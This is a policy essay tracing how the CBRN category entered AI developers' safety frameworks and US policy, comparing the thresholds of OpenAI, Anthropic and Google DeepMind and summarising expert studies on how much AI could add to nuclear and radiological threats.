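In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). Its four risk categories are cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and "Chemical, Biological, Nuclear, and Radiological (CBRN) threats". "Nuclear" and "Radiological" are in the opposite order to their letters in the abbreviation, possibly because somebody started from the abbreviation and then spelled it out.

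OpenAI's framework is one of the few documents that give a reason for grouping risks. The company grouped some of them for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list of categories short. This is a reasonable motive for a company with a small testing team, but it has no bearing on whether the four weapons are alike. OpenAI's arguments for keeping its categories separate also count against grouping the four. It pointed out that a model's abilities may improve at different rates in different domains, and that separate categories let it use specialists and tailor safeguards. The same is true within CBRN, where a virologist cannot judge a bomb design and a model may become useful in chemistry before it is useful in anything nuclear. OpenAI itself notes in the framework that biological and chemical weapons have less onerous material requirements.

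Two documents called for by the executive order came out in 2024. The Department of Homeland Security completed its report on AI and CBRN threats in April and published it in June. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, issued a generative AI profile to accompany its general guide on managing AI risks. The profile lists "CBRN Information or Capabilities" as one of twelve risks. NIST chose a broader label than the order required. The order's request for the profile didn't mention weapons, and its neighbouring request for tests of dangerous capabilities gave only cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

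The abbreviation was also becoming more important within companies. In 2023 Anthropic used CBRN as an example of misuse. Its revised policy of October 2024 made the development of CBRN weapons a named capability that would require stronger safeguards (Anthropic, 2024).

The table shows which weapons the documents named. Executive Order 14110 has three rows because its lists differ.

| Document | Date | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
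|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 system card | March 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White House, voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, first scaling policy | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110, model definition | October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110, Energy Department tools | October 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
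| Executive Order 14110, interim company reports | October 2023 | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN | April 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST generative AI profile | July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Biological weapons are in every row. Each of the other three is missing at least once, and no document explains why.

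### How the words travelled

Some phrases clearly passed from one document to the next. The White House commitments described the danger as AI systems that "lower barriers to entry" for "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". Three months later, the executive order referred to lowering "the barrier of entry" for people who want to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. The drafters had also added nuclear weapons to the list, although the new verb, "synthesize", fits a nerve agent or a virus better than an atomic bomb.

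The phrase then appeared in the European Union's AI Act (2024). An explanatory passage, which Convergence Analysis quotes, covers "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" and the ways in which "barriers to entry can be lowered". It then repeats the White House's list of development, design, acquisition and use, so the text is nearly the same as the American one except that it restores nuclear weapons. The passage attributes the concern to "international approaches", which probably refers to the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments issued on the day Biden signed his order. That code has almost the same sentence.

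It is harder to show how the category first reached the AI companies, but one likely route is the experts they hired. To test GPT-4, OpenAI sought experts in chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk, among other fields. According to Gaulkin, the testers included specialists in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours with the model. She thought the exercise was worthwhile partly because it got policymakers and technologists talking to each other.

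People who have spent their careers on warheads or nerve agents will naturally test for them. OpenAI recognised this problem, warning in the system card that its way of finding experts probably favoured the risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". But the evidence that these experts brought the four-part list with them is circumstantial. OpenAI didn't say who chose NATO's definition, and Kahn mostly tested whether the model could help with disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data, which are not CBRN subjects. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker still, since the only weapons experts it mentions consulting were in biosecurity and would not have needed the chemical, radiological and nuclear categories.

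The agencies provide firmer evidence, because the wording of each one's task matches its existing responsibilities. When the executive order asked the Department of Homeland Security for a report on AI and CBRN, the work went to the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which had dealt with all four kinds of weapon since 2017 and had no reason to split the subject. The order also told the department to consult private AI laboratories, so company staff would have discussed their models with officials under the CBRN heading. The Department of Energy's list begins with nuclear threats and nonproliferation, which are the department's own specialities, and ends with energy security. The text doesn't show whether the agencies asked for that wording or the White House wrote it for them.

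Existing law had less influence than one might expect, and drafters seem to have copied mainly from one another's documents. The executive order cites statutes for its definitions of artificial intelligence, critical infrastructure and several other terms, but none for CBRN weapons. It uses neither of Congress's definitions of weapons of mass destruction. The 1994 definition includes hand grenades, so adopting it would have made help with one grounds for calling a model dangerous. OpenAI copied NATO's definition, which is alliance policy and doesn't legally bind companies.

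The dates limit who could have copied the abbreviation from whom. Anthropic published its policy about six weeks before the executive order, so it did not take the abbreviation from the finished text, although it said it had drawn on "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. OpenAI published its framework seven weeks after the order and could have taken the abbreviation from the order or from Anthropic. It could also have started from its own list of March 2023, which already included the four types of weapon and lacked only the abbreviation.

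### Google DeepMind starts with biology

Google DeepMind began with a narrower scope. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, covered four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Biosecurity was the only weapons domain, even though ten months earlier Google had signed the White House commitments, which mentioned chemical and radiological risks.

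Google explained that it chose biology because many biological threats were out of reach for non-experts who lacked the knowledge, and a language model might fill that gap. The argument doesn't transfer easily to a weapon that depends on enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply. The framework listed "Chemical, radiological, and nuclear risks" as possible additions and said that Google DeepMind's existing evaluations already covered them. The company was therefore testing for all four kinds of weapon, but it had written a threshold, with a promise to act, only for biology.

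*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary from the time, mostly approved of DeepMind's approach, which it contrasted with OpenAI's general CBRN category. It argued that biological risks seemed much more frightening because of how they scale and because AI could probably help with them easily. It said that chemical, radiological and nuclear risks would also need checking, but at lower priority.

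Google later widened the domain. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models that assist with a "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" threat. It sets one threshold for severe harm and a lower one for significant harm, and each applies to all four kinds of weapon. The change was in place by December 2025, when METR counted Google DeepMind among the companies that covered CBRN as a whole. It probably came with version 2.0, which Google DeepMind (2025) adopted that February.

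Google's account of past changes doesn't explain the widening, because it describes only what is new in version 3.1 and gives just the dates of earlier versions. The company may have brought the policy into line with tests it was already running. It may also have wanted to match OpenAI, Anthropic and the language of the EU's new law. Neither explanation would mean Google had learned anything new about radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2026 framework does cite the difficulty of defending against "certain CBRN threats" as a reason for strong protection of a model's files, but without specifying which ones.

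### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order that cancelled many of his predecessor's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives that date. But in a December 2025 order published in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump links the revocation to a separate AI order of 23 January and calls the earlier policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

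The revocation removed the official definition of a dual-use foundation model and the basis for making companies report their tests. By then the label had already spread. Homeland Security and NIST had published their documents, and the companies had put CBRN into policies that did not depend on the order. The new administration also used the category, in its homeland security version, CBRNE. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for testing the most advanced models for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

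In June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that again singles out the most powerful models. It creates a category of "covered frontier model" and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting the government's senior cybersecurity and science officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked.

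## What a model could add to a nuclear or radiological threat, and why both were included

To make and use a nuclear or radiological weapon, someone has to want to do it, learn how, obtain the material, build a device and get it to a target. An attacker who fails at any of these steps can't carry out the attack. A model's contribution to the threat therefore depends on whether it helps with the step that usually stops people.

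Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, apply roughly this test to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for their year-long study, which combined interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions. Between 20 and 42 specialists answered most of the core nuclear questions. Bajema and Zarka chose people who advise governments because there are few historical cases of anyone using AI in a weapons programme, so their findings are informed opinion. The survey had no separate section on radiological weapons.

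### The nuclear pathway

Bajema and Zarka think that most writing on AI and weapons neglects intent. Terrorists can get guns and ordinary explosives far more easily than anything nuclear, and the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed observed that such groups tend to stick with methods they know. Governments seek nuclear weapons for political reasons, such as fear of a neighbour. A model doesn't give terrorists or governments a motive, but it could indirectly affect a government's decision if that government had thought a bomb too difficult to build and came to believe that AI had made it feasible.

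A chatbot can help most by supplying knowledge, but a lack of knowledge may not be what stops would-be builders. According to Bajema and Zarka, the basic science is rather simple and well covered in open literature, while governments keep the critical design details secret. A model can explain the published science faster than a library can. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, go further and say that a group without state backing might be able to build a crude device from information that is already public. They rely on an article from 2006, sixteen years before ChatGPT. If the article was right, something other than a lack of information has been stopping these groups.

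A user also has to recognise wrong answers. Many of the experts told Bajema and Zarka that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. This is a fair point about a chatbot that answers single questions, but it is less convincing for a system that could coach someone for months and correct their mistakes.

Getting the nuclear material is the step that stops a terrorist group from building a bomb. Making weapons-usable uranium or plutonium takes large industrial plants, so a group would have to steal the material or get it from a government. Bajema and Zarka head their nuclear findings "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning that AI, given good data, might help a state run an enrichment plant better but cannot replace the plant.

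Construction requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. A model can suggest what to try when something goes wrong, but someone still has to do the work. Bajema and Zarka expect this limit to weaken if AI is combined with capable robots.

A state would want to deliver a weapon by missile or aircraft. The experts expected AI to improve navigation and targeting, although this is a job for specialised military software more than for a public chatbot. A terrorist group would have to move a device secretly, and a model could help plan the journey. Amazon tested a similar smuggling scenario and found no material uplift.

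Help with knowledge, construction or delivery does little for a terrorist group that cannot get the material. A model would add most to the danger by helping someone steal that material.

### The radiological pathway

Expertise was never much of an obstacle to building a dirty bomb, so a model's help would matter less. The hard part is again getting the material, although hospitals and factories cannot guard every radioactive source as closely as a weapons store. In 1987 two scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a source from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. The accident shows that obtaining a dangerous source doesn't always take skill. It also gives some idea of the scale of harm, since it was one of the worst accidents of its kind and killed fewer people than many ordinary bombs.

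Some of the barriers to obtaining radioactive sources are paperwork. In 2007, investigators working for the US Congress obtained a genuine licence to buy radioactive material for a fake company, and the regulator then tightened its checks. A model that writes convincing applications could plausibly help with this kind of deception, though the investigators succeeded without one.

This may be relevant to Amazon's most surprising result, that radiological plans were the only ones with material uplift. The result doesn't show how much of the real obstacle the model removed, because a plan can improve by including better ideas about obtaining a source or simply by reading better to an expert. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the view that knowledge hardly matters for a dirty bomb.

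AI could also increase the harm after an attack. The experts in Bajema and Zarka's survey agreed strongly that false reports written by AI could spread panic and hamper the response to a biological or chemical attack. This seems to apply at least as well to a dirty bomb, because the American regulator expects fear to cause much of the damage. But writing false news reports is a general ability, so a developer would not find it by asking a model about radiation.

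An attacker could also cause a radiological disaster without building a weapon, by sabotaging a nuclear power station. The radioactive material is already there, and the release could be far larger than anything from a stolen hospital source. Case Lackner and Kara cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident as an example of what could happen. The obstacle here is the site's security, including its guards, barriers, computer defences and safety systems.

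Some specialists think people exaggerate this danger too. Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) is about terrorists or rogue states seizing small reactors in developing countries, not AI. The memo calls the concern valid but highly overstated, arguing that existing institutions and reactor technology make it extremely difficult to turn civilian nuclear power into a weapon. Its assessment warrants some caution because it favours nuclear exports, though it still expects new nuclear countries to keep their sites secure.

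### What the Frontier Model Forum found

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum worked with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation, to bring developers together with nuclear security specialists. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026), published on 30 January, describes a series of virtual and in-person workshops. Case Lackner and Kara, who wrote the Center's account with the Forum's funding, mention two virtual meetings, in July and October, and several consultations.

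The participants avoided weapon design, partly because it would have required classified information. They asked how AI might affect the security of civilian nuclear sites. The nuclear experts consistently named two outcomes as the most severe:

- theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that someone could potentially use in a nuclear device;
- sabotage of a nuclear facility that severely harms people and the environment.

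In both cases the attacker has to defeat a site's security, and the Forum identifies three abilities of AI models that could help. The first is combining scattered public information. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public, and details about its sites appear in licence applications, environmental reviews and court records. In the past, people often had to request these documents one at a time and read through them themselves. A model can read thousands of pages and draw conclusions that no single page contains. Case Lackner and Kara report that the experts generally considered this the primary risk, and that a model might infer what officials had blacked out.

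The Forum is also concerned that a model could help plan a complex attack or manipulate people and systems. For example, it could write convincing messages to deceive staff, or help an outsider find and recruit an employee. Case Lackner and Kara add that it could write code for a cyberattack, either to do damage directly or to support a physical break-in.

None of these abilities is specifically nuclear. The Forum notes that they matter equally for other critical infrastructure and that it is hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful on its own. Both points fit poorly with a category organised by type of weapon. A developer could ask a model thousands of questions about nuclear physics without learning whether it would help someone get past a guard.

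The experts thought AI's help would be limited mainly to choosing a weak target and preparing the attack. At the highest-risk sites, an attacker would probably still have to get inside. Nuclear sites use several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, the others still work, and some keep critical control systems disconnected from outside networks. Some participants said software could already sift large amounts of data before the latest models appeared, so it was unclear how much of the help was new. These judgements were about the models of 2025, and Case Lackner and Kara warn that new capabilities could bring new risks.

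The Forum regards access to material as the "principal bottleneck", so it suggests that strengthening and testing security at nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than focusing on what AI models can do. This conclusion is convenient for an association of AI companies, because it leaves much of the work to others. Case Lackner and Kara also expect most of the responsibility to fall on the nuclear security community.

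But there are good reasons for the conclusion apart from the companies' interests. Anyone can disable the safeguards on a model whose files are publicly available, and no AI company can know the weaknesses of every nuclear site. The claim about material doesn't depend on the Forum, since the National Academies and the experts in the Pentagon-funded study say much the same.

The Forum's findings cover bomb material and reactors, but not the theft of a radioactive source for a dirty bomb, the attack most people associate with the R in CBRN. Case Lackner and Kara say in a footnote that AI might also help someone overcome security at places that hold strong radioactive sources, but they excluded those places from the workshops to keep the project manageable.

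### Help for governments

Getting material is a different problem for a government than for a terrorist group. A government can build its own plants, but it has to pay for them, staff them and often hide them from inspectors. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI could help with all of this.

Allison and Herzog's argument is mainly about concealment. For decades, international inspectors and intelligence agencies have looked for the large plants that make weapons material, because a bomb can then be assembled in small buildings where the work is hard to see. Allison and Herzog think general-purpose models may soon give a government expertise that it would otherwise have to recruit. Combined with 3D printing, AI might also let the government make parts at home instead of buying them abroad, where export controls could catch the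 purchase. Companies will improve these models for commercial reasons, whereas inspectors tend to get better tools only after a crisis.

Allison and Herzog turn this into a simple model. At each time *t* they give would-be nuclear states a score *P* for their ability to hide a programme, and the rest of the world a score *D* for its ability to detect one. The balance between them is

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*),

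where RAI stands for "Relative Advantage Index". *P* begins at 20 and *D* at 50, so the detectors start well ahead. *P* then climbs along an S-shaped curve to a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits on materials and production. *D* rises in occasional steps.

They also assume that about ten capable states each have a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting a secret programme. If the technology that helps them doubles every three years, the model gives a 16 percent chance of at least one undetected programme within a decade. If it doubles every seven months, the chance is 33 percent. That rises to 76 percent if governments also become up to four times as likely to try once hiding looks easy. A large early investment in detection nearly removes the risk in the slow case, but cuts the expected number of undetected attempts only from 1.44 to 0.90 in the most extreme case.

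The increase from 33 to 76 percent comes from an assumption about how governments would behave. Allison and Herzog say they chose the relevant values for plausibility, not from precedent, and that the index is not meant to predict anything. The seven-month doubling time comes from AI progress in general, and nobody has shown that the ability to hide an enrichment plant improves at the same rate. The calculation shows what would have to be true for the danger to be large, but it isn't evidence that those conditions hold.

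According to Allison and Herzog, the ten capable states already know how to produce nuclear material, so a lack of knowledge cannot be what holds them back. To add to the threat from these states, a model would have to make a weapon cheaper or easier to hide.

Bajema and Zarka agree that capable states would gain the most from AI, but they expect a smaller effect because the most useful systems would need specialised data that is often secret, and experienced nuclear states have already refined their designs by other means. In their view, AI could help newer programmes more, for instance with manufacturing or with finding weak points in supply chains. Allison and Herzog cite a sceptic, Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to fit new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. They reply that AI is different because it is so widely used that most countries will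 already have people who know how to work with it. That seems right for office software and ordinary programming, but less obviously so for a secret weapons programme, where AI engineers and nuclear engineers may not be allowed to talk to each other.

The case for a stronger link between AI and nuclear or radiological threats is strongest where the user is a government or the target is an existing nuclear site. Measuring how much a model helps a non-expert build a weapon would miss most of these threats.

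### The reasons developers gave

These analyses don't explain why AI companies included nuclear and radiological weapons, because most of the early policies predate them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both adopted all four CBRN categories by the end of 2023. Their reasons have to be found in documents from that time, which give very little explanation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is the most informative, but its remark about "operational efficiencies" concerns grouping in general, not CBRN. The combinations it spells out, such as placing deception under persuasion and AI research under model autonomy, do not include the four kinds of weapon. Applying the remark to them is reasonable, but it is only an inference. Efficiency would also explain only why the four share a heading, not why OpenAI wanted to track nuclear and radiological threats at all.

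Severity comes closer to explaining why both threats were included. OpenAI says it looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It defines a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. A nuclear explosion in a city would easily meet this definition, and a major reactor release could. A dirty bomb would probably meet it only through economic damage. By this reasoning, a company tracks a threat because the outcome would be terrible, even if a model's contribution seems small. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that in 2025 OpenAI moved both threats from its main categories to a list for further research, despite their severity.

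OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy, lists all four kinds of threat together and bases the list partly on input from governments and on legal and policy requirements. This is good evidence that official language can keep the four grouped together, but it doesn't show why OpenAI chose the category in 2023.

### The reasons that have to be inferred

Nuclear and radiological threats were probably included in large part because the definition OpenAI inherited already covered them. OpenAI had copied a four-part definition from NATO for its GPT-4 tests, and by the time of the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023 it was listing "CBRN" among the risks it meant to track. A company that starts from an established list can keep all of it without explanation, but removing an item requires a decision that it may have to defend.

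A category borrowed from another field can end up covering unexpected risks. Convergence Analysis's 2024 review of AI regulation explained how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, but its section on "radiological and nuclear" risks was mostly about the danger that someone might put AI in charge of nuclear weapons or power stations. One reader commented that he had been ready to object that AI would not be very useful to a nuclear weapons programme, but conceded that the dangers in the review were more realistic. Those dangers are serious, but testing whether a chatbot helps someone build a bomb does not measure them.

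Government agencies gave companies another reason to keep the N in CBRN. President Biden's executive order required the Department of Energy to build tests for AI models, and the department already employed nuclear experts. A developer with a willing expert partner has less reason to drop a domain it couldn't assess alone. No company says this affected its choice, and Anthropic's first policy came out before the order.

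Adding another kind of weapon to a policy also costs a company almost nothing unless it later designs a separate test and hires specialists for that weapon. Anthropic cautioned early on that some of the four domains might lose relevance, which suggests that it included them provisionally and expected to decide later which ones to keep.

Secrecy may also have encouraged caution. A developer without access to sensitive information can't easily show that a model's nuclear answers are harmless, so it may prefer to keep the risk on its list. But the same lack of access could justify leaving the risk off, because a company may not want to promise action at a threshold it can't test.

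These reasons fit nuclear weapons much better than radiological ones. The possible death toll from a nuclear explosion would justify some attention even if a model could add very little. Few experts expect a dirty bomb to kill on that scale. Radiological threats were probably included because they were already part of the abbreviation CBRN.

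## How one threshold is written for four kinds of weapon

A company that puts four kinds of weapon under one heading has to say how capable a model must be before the company acts. A general description of that level leaves open what counts for each weapon. The company can add examples to make the level concrete, but OpenAI and Anthropic took nearly all of theirs from biology.

### OpenAI's table of 2023

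In its first framework, OpenAI graded CBRN risk as low, medium, high or critical. It promised to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

A model at the low level is about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine. At the medium level, it gives experts meaningfully better help with a known threat, such as practical know-how or details of suppliers. Neither description is specific to one kind of weapon.

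The high level is more specific, and a model can reach it in two ways. It can help an expert develop a "novel threat vector", or it can help someone with basic training in a relevant field create a CBRN threat. OpenAI gives an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example of basic training, but gives no equivalent for the other weapons. A chemistry course is an easy substitute for chemical weapons, but a physics course works less well for nuclear weapons, because the student would still have no enriched uranium. Read literally, the second condition is almost impossible to meet for nuclear weapons, however good the model becomes.

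The part about novelty doesn't suit nuclear weapons either. OpenAI worried about new threats because defences against them, such as vaccines, would be weak or missing. That makes sense for a new pathogen and probably for a new nerve agent, but a nuclear weapon of a 1945 design would still destroy much of a city.

At the critical level, OpenAI's standard for a highly dangerous new threat is a "CDC Class A biological agent", meaning one in the top category of the bioterrorism threat list kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. A model also reaches this level if it enables anyone to create a known threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" without human help. "Engineering" could include building a bomb, but "synthesis" describes making a chemical or a strand of DNA, and the whole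 phrase seems to describe an automated laboratory more than a uranium enrichment plant.

OpenAI remarks that the materials for biological and chemical weapons are easier to obtain, but only in the column that explains the levels. The definitions of the levels do not distinguish these weapons from radiological and nuclear ones.

The framework also includes sample tests, with placeholders for the results. In two of them, people write instructions for developing a biological agent from the CDC's second category, with and without GPT. One test uses people with doctorates in biology, and the other uses undergraduates. After each, OpenAI adds one sentence extending the result to people trained in chemistry, nuclear and radiological fields, without saying what those people would write instructions for. A third test measures whether participants can find DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders.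 OpenAI includes no similar test for getting radioactive or fissile material.

OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them, so the table should not be judged as a finished standard. Still, anyone applying it to a nuclear or radiological weapon would have had to invent most of the criteria.

### Anthropic's two groups of users

Anthropic based its CBRN thresholds on whom a model might help. Its October 2024 policy had one such threshold, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added another in March 2025. Both appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May.

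A model crosses the older threshold, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic explains in an appendix that it compares what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with what was available online in 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

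These conditions describe an attacker who mainly lacks skill, so they fit biological weapons best and nerve agents in part. With chlorine or a dirty bomb, a science graduate may need so little instruction that a model can hardly help "significantly", unless it helps obtain the material. A small group would normally be unable to get a nuclear bomb even with a year and some money.

Anthropic also words this threshold in two ways. In the main text, the model has to help people create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. In the appendix, it has to help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one. Anthropic probably didn't intend this difference. A model that significantly helped someone steal a weapon might meet the appendix's threshold through that step alone, but to meet the main text's, it would also have to help the thief use the weapon.

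The newer threshold, CBRN-4, covers "moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams. A model crosses it by substantially improving what these programs can do, for example by designing new weapons, speeding up existing work or greatly lowering technical barriers. This threshold should suit nuclear weapons much better than the older one, because a government can make its own fissile material. Radiological weapons fit it worst, since the armies that once tested them lost interest.

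Anthropic then defined the threshold in terms of biology. Under its "current" definition, a model reaches CBRN-4 if it can raise a team with the skills of newly qualified biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. This working definition leaves out nuclear weapons, which the threshold ought to cover. A model could greatly help the engineers of a centrifuge plant and still not meet it.

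Anthropic may have a fuller standard that it doesn't publish. For CBRN-3, it keeps a confidential list of specific capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and it planned to share this list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The list may well treat each weapon separately, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

### Google DeepMind's reference scenarios

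Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) gives no biological examples. Its main CBRN threshold, "uplift level 1", covers a model that helps people with low to medium resources in certain "reference scenarios" enough to increase expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A lower level covers help that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm.

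Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so it puts different weapons on a common scale. In an invented example, one model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and another adds a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that kills 100. Each adds ten expected deaths. Google DeepMind's two levels can still separate these cases, because the first attack would be severe and the second perhaps only significant. A dirty bomb would probably belong at the lower level.

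This lets Google DeepMind take some account of the differences between weapons without naming any of them. In a post first published in September 2025, the company explained that it was sharpening its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). It added the lower level in April 2026.

The threshold's weakness is that it depends entirely on the reference scenarios, which the framework doesn't describe. If they are all about pathogens, the CBRN threshold is really a biological one. Limiting it to people with low to medium resources also seems to exclude most government nuclear programmes.

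### Any one of the four

In all three policies, help with any one of the four kinds of weapon is enough. If each weapon had its own level, the level of the category would be the highest of them:

level(CBRN) = max[level(C), level(B), level(R), level(N)].

None of the companies writes out this formula, but phrases like "a CBRN threat" are hard to read any other way. OpenAI stated the same rule for its larger risk categories. Its commitments applied when any one of them became more severe, even if the others did not.

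The rule makes it much easier to show that a model is above the threshold than to show that it is below. One convincing result for any of the four kinds of weapon is enough to place a model above it. Gupta and colleagues, for example, found material uplift only in the radiological plans, but that finding alone would have been grounds for treating the model as a CBRN concern. To declare a model below the threshold, a developer needs grounds for believing that it is below for all four.

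Anthropic deliberately makes the second task demanding. It has to argue convincingly that it has identified the most likely and consequential threats and left no substantial one untested. It then needs strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. If it can't make this case, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold, even without evidence that the model is close.

This doesn't have to mean four equally large testing programmes. A company might argue that a model's nuclear knowledge would make little difference to a small group, because the group could not get fissile material. But the company would have to make that argument, and the argument would not apply to the threshold about states.

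An invented example shows how much the combined claim can ask for. A developer is 95 percent confident that its model is below the line for biological weapons, 95 percent for chemical, 80 percent for radiological and 60 percent for nuclear. The last two figures are lower because it has done less testing there and has no access to secret information. If the four judgements are independent, its confidence that the model is below the line for all four is

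0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 0.43.

The developer thinks the model is probably below the threshold for each kind of weapon taken alone, but probably not for CBRN as a whole.

The four judgements are unlikely to be independent, since a model that reasons better in general may become more useful for several weapons at once. Whatever the dependence, the developer's confidence that the model is under the line for all four weapons must be between 30 and 60 percent. It cannot exceed 60 percent, which is the developer's confidence about nuclear weapons alone, and it reaches that figure if the model is over the line for nuclear weapons whenever it is over the line for any other weapon. It is lowest if the model is never over the line for more than one weapon, because the probabilities of error then add up to 5 + 5 + 20 + 40 = 70 percent, which leaves 30 percent.

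| Weapons the threshold covers | Confidence if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Biological and chemical | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Biological, chemical and radiological | 72% | 70% | 80% |
| All four | 43% | 30% | 60% |

The evidence about biological weapons is the same in every row. If the four judgments are independent, the developer would need to be almost 99 percent confident in each to be 95 percent confident in all four.

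The arithmetic also means that a developer that wants to declare its model below the threshold gains most from work on the weapon it understands least, even if it believes that biological weapons are the most likely to hurt people. If the developer raises its confidence about biological weapons from 95 to 99 percent, the combined figure (again assuming independence) rises only from 43 to 45 percent. If it instead raises its confidence about nuclear weapons from 60 to 90 percent, the combined figure rises to 65 percent.

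These policies don't ask for percentages, and real judgements are less tidy than this example. The 60 percent for nuclear weapons mostly reflects how little the imagined developer knows. It doesn't mean there is a 40 percent chance of a nuclear attack.

### The stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This was the company's first use of the stronger safeguards that go with the CBRN-3 threshold, which make a model harder to misuse and its files harder to steal. Anthropic's announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, said that the new measures against misuse focused narrowly on tasks related to CBRN weapons.

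In a longer report with the same title, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it was acting as a precaution because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. After releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had already decided to put stronger protections on the next model to become its most advanced, whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start improving them in use.

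Biological weapons are the only kind named in the evidence Anthropic cites. The previous model had already improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Opus 4 then did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, behaved in more concerning ways when experts red-teamed it, and was better at using software tools. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. In its safety report on Opus 4, Anthropic says the model's results on two virology tasks made the company more concerned.

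TIME described the trigger more narrowly than the company's announcement did. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical forum post from the period, cites a TIME report that evaluators had found the model might help novices build bioweapons. TIME was right about the kind of weapon, but Anthropic had concluded only that it couldn't rule out the possibility.

The safeguards were also narrower than the announcement suggests. They rely mainly on classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers as they appear, and block dangerous ones. Anthropic said in the announcement that it had trained the classifiers on "CBRN-related" examples, but specified in a footnote to the longer report that they were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it was considering whether to extend them to some other CBRN threats. In its *AI Safety Level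 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that protection is lower against approaches to CBRN weapons outside its focus. It used questions about biology to test how much the classifiers would catch.

Anthropic's evidence and safeguard both concerned biological weapons, but its threshold and announcement referred to CBRN weapons in general. The announcement isn't false, since biological weapons are CBRN weapons. But someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have believed that the new classifiers also covered nerve agents and dirty bombs.

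Other protections applied to all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic still trained the model to refuse dangerous CBRN requests, as it had with earlier models. Its security measures, which included more than 100 controls, protected the model's files from theft for any purpose.

There were also good reasons to keep the classifiers narrow. They sometimes block legitimate questions, and running them takes extra computing power. Anthropic's advisers, many of them from biosecurity, expected most of the danger to come from help over a long period, with many questions and repeated failures. A classifier built for that situation makes more sense for growing a pathogen than for making a dirty bomb, where a few answers about getting hold of a radioactive source might be all the help that matters.

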